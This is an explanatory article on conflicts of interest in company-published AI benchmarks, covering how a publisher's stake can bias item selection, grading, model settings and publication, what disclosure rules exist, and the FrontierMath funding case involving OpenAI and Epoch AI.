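# Disclosing conflicts of interest when a company publishes its own AI safety or evaluation benchmark

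## What a conflict of interest is, and how it can enter a company's own benchmark

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to track progress, buyers use them to choose between products, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them (under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk). Universities and non-profit groups write many of these tests, and so do companies that build or sell AI systems. Such a company has a stake in the scores and in whether others adopt the test. Medicine has long asked authors to disclose such stakes, and AI research has borrowed the practice.

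*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark as test datasets plus performance metrics that represent particular tasks or capabilities, typically chosen by a community of researchers as a shared way to compare models. A self-published benchmark is one designed and released by a company that sells AI systems or services tied to the results. It does not fit the last part of the definition well, because a single company chooses the test and the research community is involved only afterwards, if it adopts the test at all.

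Who runs a test is a separate matter from who wrote it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places evaluations on a spectrum of independence. First-party evaluations are done in-house, second-party evaluations under contract, and third-party evaluations independently of the developer. When a university lab independently runs a company's benchmark on that company's model, the evaluation is third-party even though the company wrote the benchmark.

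The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, drawing on work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, defined it in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. For a benchmark, the primary interest is accurate measurement. Secondary interests include money, recognition and professional advancement, and the committee regarded most of them as legitimate within limits. Policies focus on money because it is easier to count, not because it corrupts more. A conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it, so saying that a company has one does not imply that a particular test is biased.

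Conflicts also vary in severity. According to the committee, factors that make undue influence more likely include the value of the secondary interest and how much discretion the decision-maker has. It noted that standard methods leave less room for improper influence. Benchmark design has few such methods. The harm also grows with the number of people who rely on the result, which could be very large if the benchmark becomes an industry standard.

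### What a company stands to gain

A publisher has a commercial interest in its own test when it stands to gain or lose money from the results or from the test's adoption. For example, Iterate.ai sells AI systems to businesses, and *IB²*, written by three of its employees (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), ranks eleven third-party systems, several of them sold by competitors.

A positioning interest is what a benchmark's publisher stands to gain if its test becomes the standard for buyers, regulators or the field, whichever model scores best. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models against current Australian clinical policy, had no outside funding but declares that its visibility might benefit advisory work that its creator, a practising general practitioner, could offer through his consultancy.

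A company has a credibility interest in a benchmark when simply publishing it makes the company look careful, open or safe. A model developer that releases a test for deception gains some of that reputation before any outsider has run the test, regardless of how its own model scores.

Critics have written most about marketing. Eriksson and colleagues found literature that treats capability benchmarks as part of corporate sales strategy, useful for attracting customers and investors, and argues that this commercial setting discourages self-criticism. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) count prestige, citations, trust and institutional influence among the rewards of a top score. One of their warning cases is Meta's Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the model's results "were fudged a little bit". These arguments rest on incentives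 and notorious cases, and they don't establish how often a publisher's stake changes a score.

There is little direct testimony about why companies publish safety benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers, four in industry and one in academia, for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One of them, with more than ten years in evaluation, thought that corporations often develop and publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". He saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, except that a company could call its product okay. Another thought that safety benchmarks could hold developers accountable through a measure independent of their own model development, but she also worried that the benchmarks could give those developers a false sense of safety.

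The industry interviewees said they based their safety decisions on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures), user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks. Several did not know whether anybody used the benchmarks they had released. If companies do not use the benchmarks they publish to guide safety decisions, credibility seems to be a larger part of the motive for publishing them than engineering. But this evidence is limited, because it comes from five people recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media, and the remark about PR is one man's impression of other people's reasons.

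### Where the interest can enter

The Institute of Medicine committee anticipated the common objection that work should be judged on its merits, regardless of the author's finances. It answered that most people affected by a medical decision cannot judge its validity, and that experts may be able to do so only after the harm is done. The objection seems stronger for benchmarks, because a company can release its code and data and let anyone rerun the test, but how much this helps depends on the stage at which the company's interest influenced the benchmark.

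It can come in before anyone has written a question, when the publisher decides which abilities or dangers count. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model the incentive. Item j starts with weight ω_j⁰, and a firm i that spends effort ℓ_i on influence moves the weight to

ω_j = ω_j⁰ + λ ℓ_i a_ij

where a_ij marks whether the item favours the firm, and λ is the ease with which outsiders can bend the design. The return to influence rises with λ and with the value of a good score. If weights can only be 0 or 1, the formula describes leaving items in or out, which Esposito and Zhang suspect is the commoner form. A firm that owns the benchmark has nobody to lobby, so its λ is presumably as high as λ gets. The model gives the direction of the incentive and no estimate of how often firms follow it. With the items in hand, an outsider can see what the test covers and argue that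 something is missing. Topics that the company considered and dropped leave no trace in the files.

A company can also bias a test in its own favor without choosing topics that suit it. Stenstrom and colleagues use the term "instrument-fitting bias" for the distortion that arises when a firm develops a test against its own systems. Iterate.ai built IB² as an internal test of whether its systems were ready for release. The published ranking includes no Iterate products, but Stenstrom and colleagues concede that this does not remove the bias, because the tasks were shaped around Iterate systems before any competitor was tested on them. The code and data for the finished test do not record how it was developed.

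Choosing which finished test items to keep can also bias a benchmark. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case in which models A and B each solve half of all tasks in a field. A designer who keeps only the tasks that A solves and B fails will report 100% for A and zero for B. Such bias can be unintentional, and it doesn't always favour the publisher. A team that removes whatever its own model already solves, in order to keep the test hard, puts that model at a disadvantage against new models. If the company releases the items it kept, outsiders can write new ones of the same kind and check whether the gap between models remains. But companies usually don't release the rejected items, and without them outsiders can't reconstruct the filter.

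There is some evidence against the worry that a model scores higher just because its vendor's models wrote the test items. *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests how well language models understand the version rules of software packages, drew many of its items from models of several vendors. It compared each model's accuracy on the 60 items from its own vendor's family with its accuracy on the 120 items from the others. No model did significantly better on its own family's items, and Gemini did significantly worse (70.0% against 83.9%). But a ten-point advantage for GPT-4.1 was also not significant, so the comparison could miss a modest effect. The items were also proposed by models, with no sales team choosing among them.

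A conflict of interest can also enter through grading. When answers are free text, many publishers use a judge model, an AI model that grades the answers of the systems under test. The publisher picks the judge and writes its instructions, and researchers have measured biases in such judges. In safety tests, people also disagree about the right grade. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed uncertainty about the labels of their items, and whoever settles those labels decides what counts as harm. If the company releases the stored answers, an outsider can grade them again with another judge or with human raters and check whether the ranking holds, but cannot see how many judges and instructions the company tried first. *AusClinBench* avoids the problem by using deterministic scoring, so anyone with the scorer and the stored outputs can recompute every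 published figure.

A conflict of interest can also affect how a company tests competitors' models, because a model's score depends on the prompt, the settings and the service that hosts it. Stenstrom and colleagues ran one model, at one declared revision and precision, through two set-ups and got scores of 77.38 and 82.54. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.11 to 10.60 points. The set-ups also used different versions of Iterate's test software, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the hosts. In another pair of runs, identical weights scored 26.12 with one host and 62.25 with another. The host with the lower score rejected requests with more than four images, and the test required thirteen.

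A publisher that tunes its own model carefully and runs a rival's on default settings can produce a lead that reflects only the difference in effort. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites research finding that developers frequently reported scores from non-standard prompting and that outside evaluators often got substantially lower scores. Releasing the prompts and settings lets a rival rerun its model properly, but doesn't show how many hours went into each model. Many publishers release too little even for a rerun. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts to replicate the results.

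Access to the answers matters because a model trained on test items can score well from memory. Publishers usually guard against this with a holdout set, meaning test items or solutions that they withhold from the developers whose models they test. A company that tests its own models is both publisher and developer, so it can have access to the holdout set. A sponsor that develops models can be in a similar position, as in the dispute over OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath mathematics problems. Training on data that only resemble the test can also raise scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the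 share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Publishing the benchmark items is an awkward remedy because it lets everyone inspect them but also lets every developer train on them. If the items stay private, readers have no way to prove the publisher wrong. In either case, an outsider cannot tell from the benchmark files what the company's training team had seen.

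### Five tests, one published

The last opening is the decision to publish, and an illustration with invented numbers shows how much it can do. Two models are equally good. On any single test the measured gap between them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, because a test samples only some of the possible tasks. The company that sells one of the models drafts five independent tests, runs them all and publishes the one most favourable to it. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the largest of the five, in standard deviations, is

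5 ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The expected lead is therefore about 1.16 × 3 = 3.5 points. The chance of a lead of 3 points or more is 16% on one test chosen in advance and 58% on the best of five.

Every number in the publication is accurate. Releasing the full published test would not reveal the selection, since anyone who reran it on the same items would find much the same lead. The average lead over all five tests would reveal it, because the expected value of that average is zero. A sixth test by someone else most likely would too.

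Similar selection has happened in practice on Chatbot Arena, though among models instead of tests. Singh and colleagues found that a few providers could test several variants in private and publish only the best score, and they identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. A result against interest, meaning a published finding that is unfavourable to the publisher, carries some weight because this kind of selection tends to remove such findings. It is still limited evidence, since a company can accept a poor score on a test if it gets credit for having the test.

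### The case for company-made tests

Esposito and Zhang treat a valid benchmark as a public good whose private producer captures only part of its social value and so invests less than society would want. They add that costs rise as models improve, because hard items need scarce experts. In their data, the premium over normal pay was about 28 percentage points higher for experts on the hardest quarter of tasks than for those on the easiest. The data come from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and would benefit from the conclusion. Companies that fund benchmarks fill part of this gap, and when they give the tests away, academics and small firms get tests they could not have afforded.

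Companies also know things that outsiders do not. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 first-party release reports and 248 later sources, and concluded that only developers can speak with authority about matters such as the origin of training data. Independent testers still depend on developers, who decide who gets access to their models and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators can only send queries and read the replies.

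Much of the case against comes from the same sources. Reuel and colleagues found that first-party reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, while third parties covered them more broadly and rigorously. The developers interviewed for the study gave this reporting low priority unless product adoption or legal compliance depended on it. Esposito and Zhang expect private producers to supply too few independent benchmarks and too many flattering ones.

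Expertise, money and free reuse are good reasons to welcome a company's test. They are much weaker reasons to believe a ranking that includes the company's own model, because the ranking depends on the company's choices about judges, settings and publication, and because other people can produce their own rankings once they have the test.

### Disclosure and structural safeguards

In a disclosure statement, authors name the interests, funding and data access that bear on their work. Singh and colleagues candidly disclosed that some of them had submitted models from Cohere, a developer, to the leaderboard they criticise, and that they began asking questions after one of those models seemed to appear less often than proprietary rivals. This disclosure doesn't change the analysis, but it lets readers look harder at the parts that favour Cohere.

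Structural safeguards limit the influence of a conflict of interest regardless of what authors declare. Clinical trials, for example, have independent boards that monitor the data. The Institute of Medicine committee considered disclosure usually necessary but insufficient, and insisted that such reviewers have no conflicts of their own. For AI, Wohnig and colleagues propose something like a supervised exam, in which the questions are secret, every model runs in the same sealed environment, and all outputs are recorded in signed logs. Used questions are steadily retired, and researchers may then inspect them. Esposito and Zhang would also keep questions private while they are still in use, but make the surrounding procedures open and have them governed independently of the firms being tested.

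If an outside party scores the benchmark, the company no longer chooses the judge model or how rivals' models are configured. If the scorer also publishes every run, the company can't select which results to report. The company still decides what the benchmark measures, unless it hands over the test with the right to rewrite it.

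## What existing rules ask benchmark authors to declare

Whether a company must declare its interest in a benchmark depends mostly on where it publishes the test. Medical journals have detailed rules, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a short one. Preprint servers, company blogs and code repositories generally have no disclosure rules, though advertising law can apply to what a company claims there.

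### Journals, conferences and preprints

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes recommendations that many medical journals follow, along with a disclosure form for each author. On the form introduced in 2021, authors declare all support for the manuscript itself, with no time limit, and other ties from the previous 36 months, including grants, consulting fees, patents, board positions, stock options and gifts of equipment or services. They should declare ties to any third party whose interests the paper might affect, even when in doubt.

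The ICMJE also asks authors to describe what part the sponsor played in designing the study, collecting and interpreting the data, and deciding to publish. In drug research, the reassuring answer is that the sponsor had no role. A company that writes its own benchmark can't say that, because its employees did all of those things. But readers would at least learn from an honest answer whether any outsider had a say in the items or the scoring.

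The committee has no direct power over authors. It treats deliberate failure to disclose as misconduct and leaves the response to the journal, which can publish a correction or retract the paper. This applies only if the company submits its benchmark to such a journal, as Spring Health did with its mental health test.

Since 2020, NeurIPS has required authors whose papers are accepted to declare their funding (financial activities that supported the work) and competing interests (related financial activities outside it). The conference's track for datasets and evaluations uses the same paper template, so benchmark authors must make the same declarations. The track's additional requirements concern the data, such as a 2025 requirement to supply a machine-readable description of each new dataset.

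The disclosure statement goes only into the final version of the paper because it could reveal the authors' identity during anonymous review, so reviewers normally judge a benchmark without seeing what its authors have declared. NeurIPS requires a checklist at submission and rejects papers without it, but none of the sixteen questions in the 2025 version was about funding or competing interests. The template specifies no penalty for an incomplete statement.

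arXiv, the server on which many AI papers first appear, doesn't require a disclosure statement at all. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like scholarship, but they don't review it as a journal would. An author who leaves out an interest breaks no arXiv rule.

This gap matters because many safety benchmarks appear only as arXiv preprints. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, puts the share at 36%. That figure apparently counts only benchmarks with a known venue, since the 46 such preprints in the catalogue are 24% of the total. One of them, AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations, so a test can evidently become a common reference without passing through a venue that asks about interests.

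### The checklist with item G.1

The most searching question about ties to AI companies is in GUIDE-LLM, a checklist that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. It is meant for behavioural and social research that uses language models, including studies of the models themselves. It could reasonably apply to a benchmark that measures how readily a model manipulates people, but it would not apply to a test of coding ability.

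Experts chose the checklist's items in two rounds. In the first, 68 experts rated candidate items. In the second, 80 experts voted on whether to include each one, which required more than two-thirds of the votes. Fourteen items passed, including G.1, on competing interests. An item on whether test material might have leaked into a model's training data fell short and became optional. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge that some panelists were also authors.

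Item G.1 asks for any current or past funding, support or relationship with an entity that has a financial interest in language models. The examples in its explanatory text go well beyond grants:

- research funding from such a company, for this project or for others in past years
- free access to computing power or models
- present and former jobs
- personal investments, such as stocks
- a family member who works for such a company

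Authors should declare these ties whether or not they believe the ties affected the research. Feuerriegel and colleagues justify the item by pointing out that many researchers who use language models may have ties to large technology companies or have received computing resources from them. Two of the checklist's authors list Microsoft Research as their affiliation.

Authors who skip G.1 face no consequence unless a journal or conference has made the GUIDE-LLM checklist compulsory. The GUIDE-LLM website calls the core items "minimum required reporting standards", but the checklist's creators recommend flexible use and allow researchers to leave items blank.

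Two preprints show how differently authors can answer. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, tested how ten models rate the feeling of winning or losing money. Under G.1 they declared that Marks works for NatWest Group, a British bank that had no role in the research. They also reported that Vollberg's grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation paid about $70 for access to the models, and that no AI company provided money, computing or access. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of data visualisations, has a one-line answer, "No funding or collaboration with LLM developers." That answer doesn't cover investments, former jobs or relatives, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers had no such ties or didn't consider them.

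Neither study is a company's benchmark. If a model developer's staff filled in G.1 for such a benchmark, they would have to declare their jobs, any shares or options, and their free use of the company's models. This would make the commercial interest plain but reveal less about a positioning interest, because G.1 covers authors' ties to firms and not what a firm gains when others adopt its test.

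### Standards for evaluations and for auditors

STREAM is a reporting standard for the chemical and biological safety tests that developers describe when they release a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reproduces its 28 criteria. None covers who paid for a test or what its authors stand to gain, but several cover parts of a test that a conflict of interest can influence. A developer should explain how it created the grading criteria, which model graded the answers, whether it compared that model with human or other automated graders, and what results would have disproved its conclusions.

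Questions about method can reveal things that a statement of interests would not. STREAM asks developers to report any departure from a benchmark's standard method, and OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows why this is useful. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. On that version, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggested no progress in a dangerous skill. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they had to identify every correct answer. On this version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this is not evidence of concealment. But a reader who knew only that OpenAI had an interest in the result could not have worked out that the format hid a difference between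 the models.

STREAM is voluntary. Reed and colleagues examined three model reports that predate the standard and found that they complied only partly with its criteria. No report gave an example question from its benchmarks, full details of how the developer prompted the model, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

Official guidance doesn't require benchmark authors to disclose conflicts of interest. The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, but NIST guidance of this kind is voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, and providers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to using independent outside evaluators as well as their own for the models with the greatest potential for harm, with some exceptions. This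 commitment doesn't require a disclosure statement in a benchmark paper, and it doesn't bind a company that publishes tests without providing such a model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes much stricter terms for the people who check AI companies' safety claims. Miles Brundage and his co-authors define independent auditors as third parties free from commercial or political influence. Besides mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, they propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

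One condition Brundage and his co-authors set is that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, instead of only validating the ones a company has selected. An outside firm that reran a developer's benchmark exactly as written would therefore fall short of the proposal, even if it had no financial conflicts of interest. For enforcement, they suggest a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. These recommendations don't bind benchmark authors. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that could gain from more demand for audits, including Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company.

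### Advertising law

US advertising law applies to some benchmark announcements, but it targets misleading claims and imposes no general duty to publish a disclosure statement. Under the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, a seller and an endorser must disclose a "material connection", such as a payment, if it could affect how much weight people give the endorsement and people would not expect it. For example, if a company pays an outside professor to praise its model, the payment must be disclosed. The rule does not cover a company that announces under its own name that its model leads its own test, because readers can see who is making the claim.

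A company takes a greater legal risk if it publishes a ranking under another name. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 forbids a business from misrepresenting an organisation it controls as an independent source of opinions about a category of products that includes its own. A developer could breach this rule by running a "safety institute" that presents itself as independent and ranks the developer's model against rivals. Knowing violations carry civil penalties.

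The requirement to substantiate claims is likely to matter more often. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it, and if they cite tests, the tests must support the claim. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, and that Workado had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing.

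The same reasoning would apply to a safety benchmark. A developer can truthfully say that its model scored highest on its own test. If it advertises the model as the safest on the market, it needs evidence that the test measures safety in actual use. It could also mislead by omission if it ran five tests and mentioned only the best result. This argument rests on general principles, and a blog post that describes a free test without promoting a product may not count as advertising.

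Competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, but it is difficult to bring such a claim against a research paper. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a company-funded article that compared rival treatments for premature babies. The court held that, where scientists genuinely disagree, conclusions drawn from non-fraudulent data are not grounds for such a claim if the authors accurately described their data and methods. It also noted that the authors had disclosed their potential conflicts of interest. This gives a company some legal reason to include a disclosure even where no venue asks for one.

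### One test released in four places

Suppose a model developer writes a test of whether AI systems deceive their users, and runs it on its own model and five rivals. In May it submits a paper to NeurIPS and posts it on arXiv. It also announces the results on its blog and puts the questions and code in a public repository.

| Release | Must it carry a disclosure statement? | What else applies | If the company leaves the statement out |
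|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper (NeurIPS) | Yes, in the final version of an accepted paper | Checklist at submission, with no question on interests | It breaks a conference rule, but the template names no penalty |
| Preprint (arXiv) | No | Moderation for topic and scholarly form | Nothing |
| Blog post | No, if the company writes under its own name | Advertising law, if the post promotes a product | Nothing for the omission alone, but the FTC or a rival may act on misleading claims |
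| Code repository | No | Advertising law, if the accompanying text promotes a product | Nothing for the omission alone |

NeurIPS usually announces its decisions in September and collects final papers in October. People can therefore cite the test, run it and write news stories about it for about five months before any rule requires a statement. If NeurIPS rejects the paper, the requirement never applies.

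The company could close this gap by writing one paragraph in May and putting it in all four places. The repository needs its own copy because people who download the questions may never open the paper. That copy also needs updating if the company launches a product that competes in the ranking after the test comes out. Repositories in the field are not commonly maintained, and Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 catalogued benchmarks as stale.

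### How often benchmarks state their interests

Two surveys of safety benchmarks from 2026 did not record whether the benchmarks disclosed funding or competing interests, so they do not show how often this happens. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coded 210 benchmarks for matters such as the type of risk, the use of fixed data, the treatment of uncertainty and whether the definitions of harm rested on an outside standard, but not for funding or authors' interests. The fields that Solanke describes for the catalogue of 195 benchmarks include licence, purpose and method of creation, but not funding or interests.

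Yu and colleagues' checklist for future benchmark designers has the same gap. The closest of its 37 items asks authors to state whose values inform their judgements of harm, such as those of experts, policymakers or affected communities. A company could answer this fully without mentioning that it sells one of the models in the ranking.

Both surveys criticize how benchmark authors document their work. Yu and colleagues found, for example, that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly specified which risks they did not cover. Neither survey counted disclosures, probably because researchers in this field think of benchmark quality as mostly a matter of method.

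Counting the papers that include conflict-of-interest statements would not be hard, since both surveys have already identified the benchmarks and someone would only need to read the papers. The count would be most useful if it separated company benchmarks from university ones, because a university team that makes no statement may have nothing to declare, whereas a company that ranks its own product always has a conflict to declare.

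## FrontierMath and the late disclosure of OpenAI's funding

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days to solve. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that sells no AI models, published it. Although that means FrontierMath isn't strictly a self-published benchmark, it belongs here because OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at its core, and then used the benchmark to present a new model, o3. When OpenAI releases a benchmark under its own name, readers can at least see whose test it is, but readers of FrontierMath saw the name of a non-profit and had little reason to look for a company's interest.

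### From launch to apology

Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. Its paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. That day, Epoch added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

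In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had been kept in the dark about the link to OpenAI, as Meyer (2025) recounts in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote, in a reply quoted in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). Epoch then published a fuller account, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Four facts had been missing:

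- Funding: the public first heard of OpenAI's "support" about six weeks after the launch. Many contributors did not know that an AI company was paying for the work.
- Ownership: Epoch first stated in January 2025 that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems.
- Access: OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. Most contributors had believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the LessWrong post.
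- Training: OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. The public learned of this agreement, too, in January.

OpenAI's funding gave it an interest in the benchmark, but its access to the solutions mattered more for interpreting o3's score because OpenAI could have used them to influence the result.

### What the contract restricted

Epoch later said its contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly, and gave no end date for this requirement. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch and received it before the o3 announcement. Besiroglu had earlier said, "We were restricted from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched." That could describe a fixed embargo, and some press reports took it that way. Under either arrangement, OpenAI controlled when the public found out.

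The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch admitted that its communication with them should have been more systematic, so it was responsible for not telling them. It was also slow to disclose the details after OpenAI gave permission. The December footnote left out ownership and access, and Epoch's clarification gives no contractual reason for the omission.

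Other terms of the contract gave OpenAI an advantage over its competitors. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run most of the benchmark in-house as often as it liked, while its rivals had to wait for Epoch's results. In-house access is useful even to a company that never trains on the problems, because it can run a hard test on each experimental version of a model to see which changes help.

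Besiroglu described the verbal agreement as covering only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all, but outsiders have no way to check this.

### What the holdout set can verify

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. For each FrontierMath problem, a model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, and Epoch's software grades the answer. A model trained on the solutions OpenAI did have should do noticeably better on those problems than on the held-out ones.

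Epoch has since reported such comparisons. The core problems fall into three tiers of difficulty, and 290 of them are private. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 statements and 237 of the solutions, which leaves 53 solutions that only Epoch holds. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch found that the difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation shows how little a holdout set of this size can settle. The standard error of the difference is

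√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. The holdout set could expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but it can't rule out a moderate advantage. The comparison also assumes that the held-out problems are about as hard as the rest.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the holdout set was an illusion because OpenAI could read the questions in advance. If Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, he reasoned, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. Romer had no evidence that OpenAI planned to do this, but he was right that withholding only the solutions is a weak safeguard. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had described a stronger one a few days earlier, when he wrote that Epoch would test o3 on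 problems OpenAI had never seen.

Epoch built a stronger holdout set into Tier 4, a later collection of 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on several high-compute runs, states that GPT-5 Pro had solved eight of the problems at least once, five of them held out. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others, though Epoch did not find this difference significant either. The samples are small but give no sign that OpenAI's models depend on solutions the company has seen.

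Even a full holdout set becomes less secret with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. Epoch ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for this reason, but it can't do that with a model that only the developer hosts. A holdout set also can't reveal every benefit of privileged access. If OpenAI used the problems it had to find better training methods, its models would improve on the held-out problems too. The scores would then reflect real ability, but rivals would not have had the same help.

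### Two scores for o3

OpenAI ran the December test of o3 itself. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said during the launch broadcast that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model could use a lot of computing power on each answer. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes that figure as a likely upper bound, which OpenAI reached with more computing power than the public version of o3 uses.

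Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that Epoch published its own results on 18 April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3. The model scored about 10%. According to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, OpenAI's explanation was that it had tuned the released model for speed.

In its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gives three possible reasons why its results differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and work in steps) or allowed more computing power. It also used the 180 problems available in November 2024, whereas Epoch used 290 from February 2025.

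The change of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained all 180 problems and o3 had solved only those same 45, it would still have scored more than 15%. Differences in the model, the scaffold or the computing power therefore seem likely to explain part of the drop.

All of this could have happened without misconduct. The low score is weak evidence that OpenAI had not trained o3 on the solutions. OpenAI held most of the solutions to the problems in Epoch's run, so memorised answers should have helped there too. But this evidence is inconclusive, because the released model may have been trained differently from the one OpenAI tested in December.

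People who read "25%" in December could easily have mistaken it for a forecast of how the product would perform. To avoid that mistake, they needed to know who had run the test, on which problems and with how much computing power, which a declaration of OpenAI's funding would not have told them. This case also provides only one pair of scores, so Epoch's wider comparison of self-reported and independent results is better evidence of whether developers' figures tend to be too high.

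### Arguments for and against the arrangement

Epoch's main defence was cost. It says it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments and philanthropic funders pay for more evaluation outside the leading AI companies, and lists Epoch among the organisations that already do some of it.

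The other defence is that the score may have been sound. Scientific American reports that Epoch hired Glazer in September 2024 to work on the benchmark, so he knew it well. In January 2025 he said that, in his personal opinion, OpenAI's score was legitimate and the company had "no incentive to lie about internal benchmarking performances". He added that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had done its own evaluation. His opinion deserves some weight, but Epoch's reputation was at stake.

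Romer thought Glazer had misjudged the incentives. A scientist who is caught lying can lose their career, so the threat of exposure keeps most scientists honest. A company in a winner-take-all market may need people to believe a false claim only until it has an unbeatable lead. This is a reason to want independent tests, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lied about o3. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch published its assessment three months later. He was still partly right, because OpenAI had already seen the test's problem statements.

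Meyer reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful." Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain its business arrangement with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, for instance by generating similar problems from it. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about training when the article appeared on 21 January.

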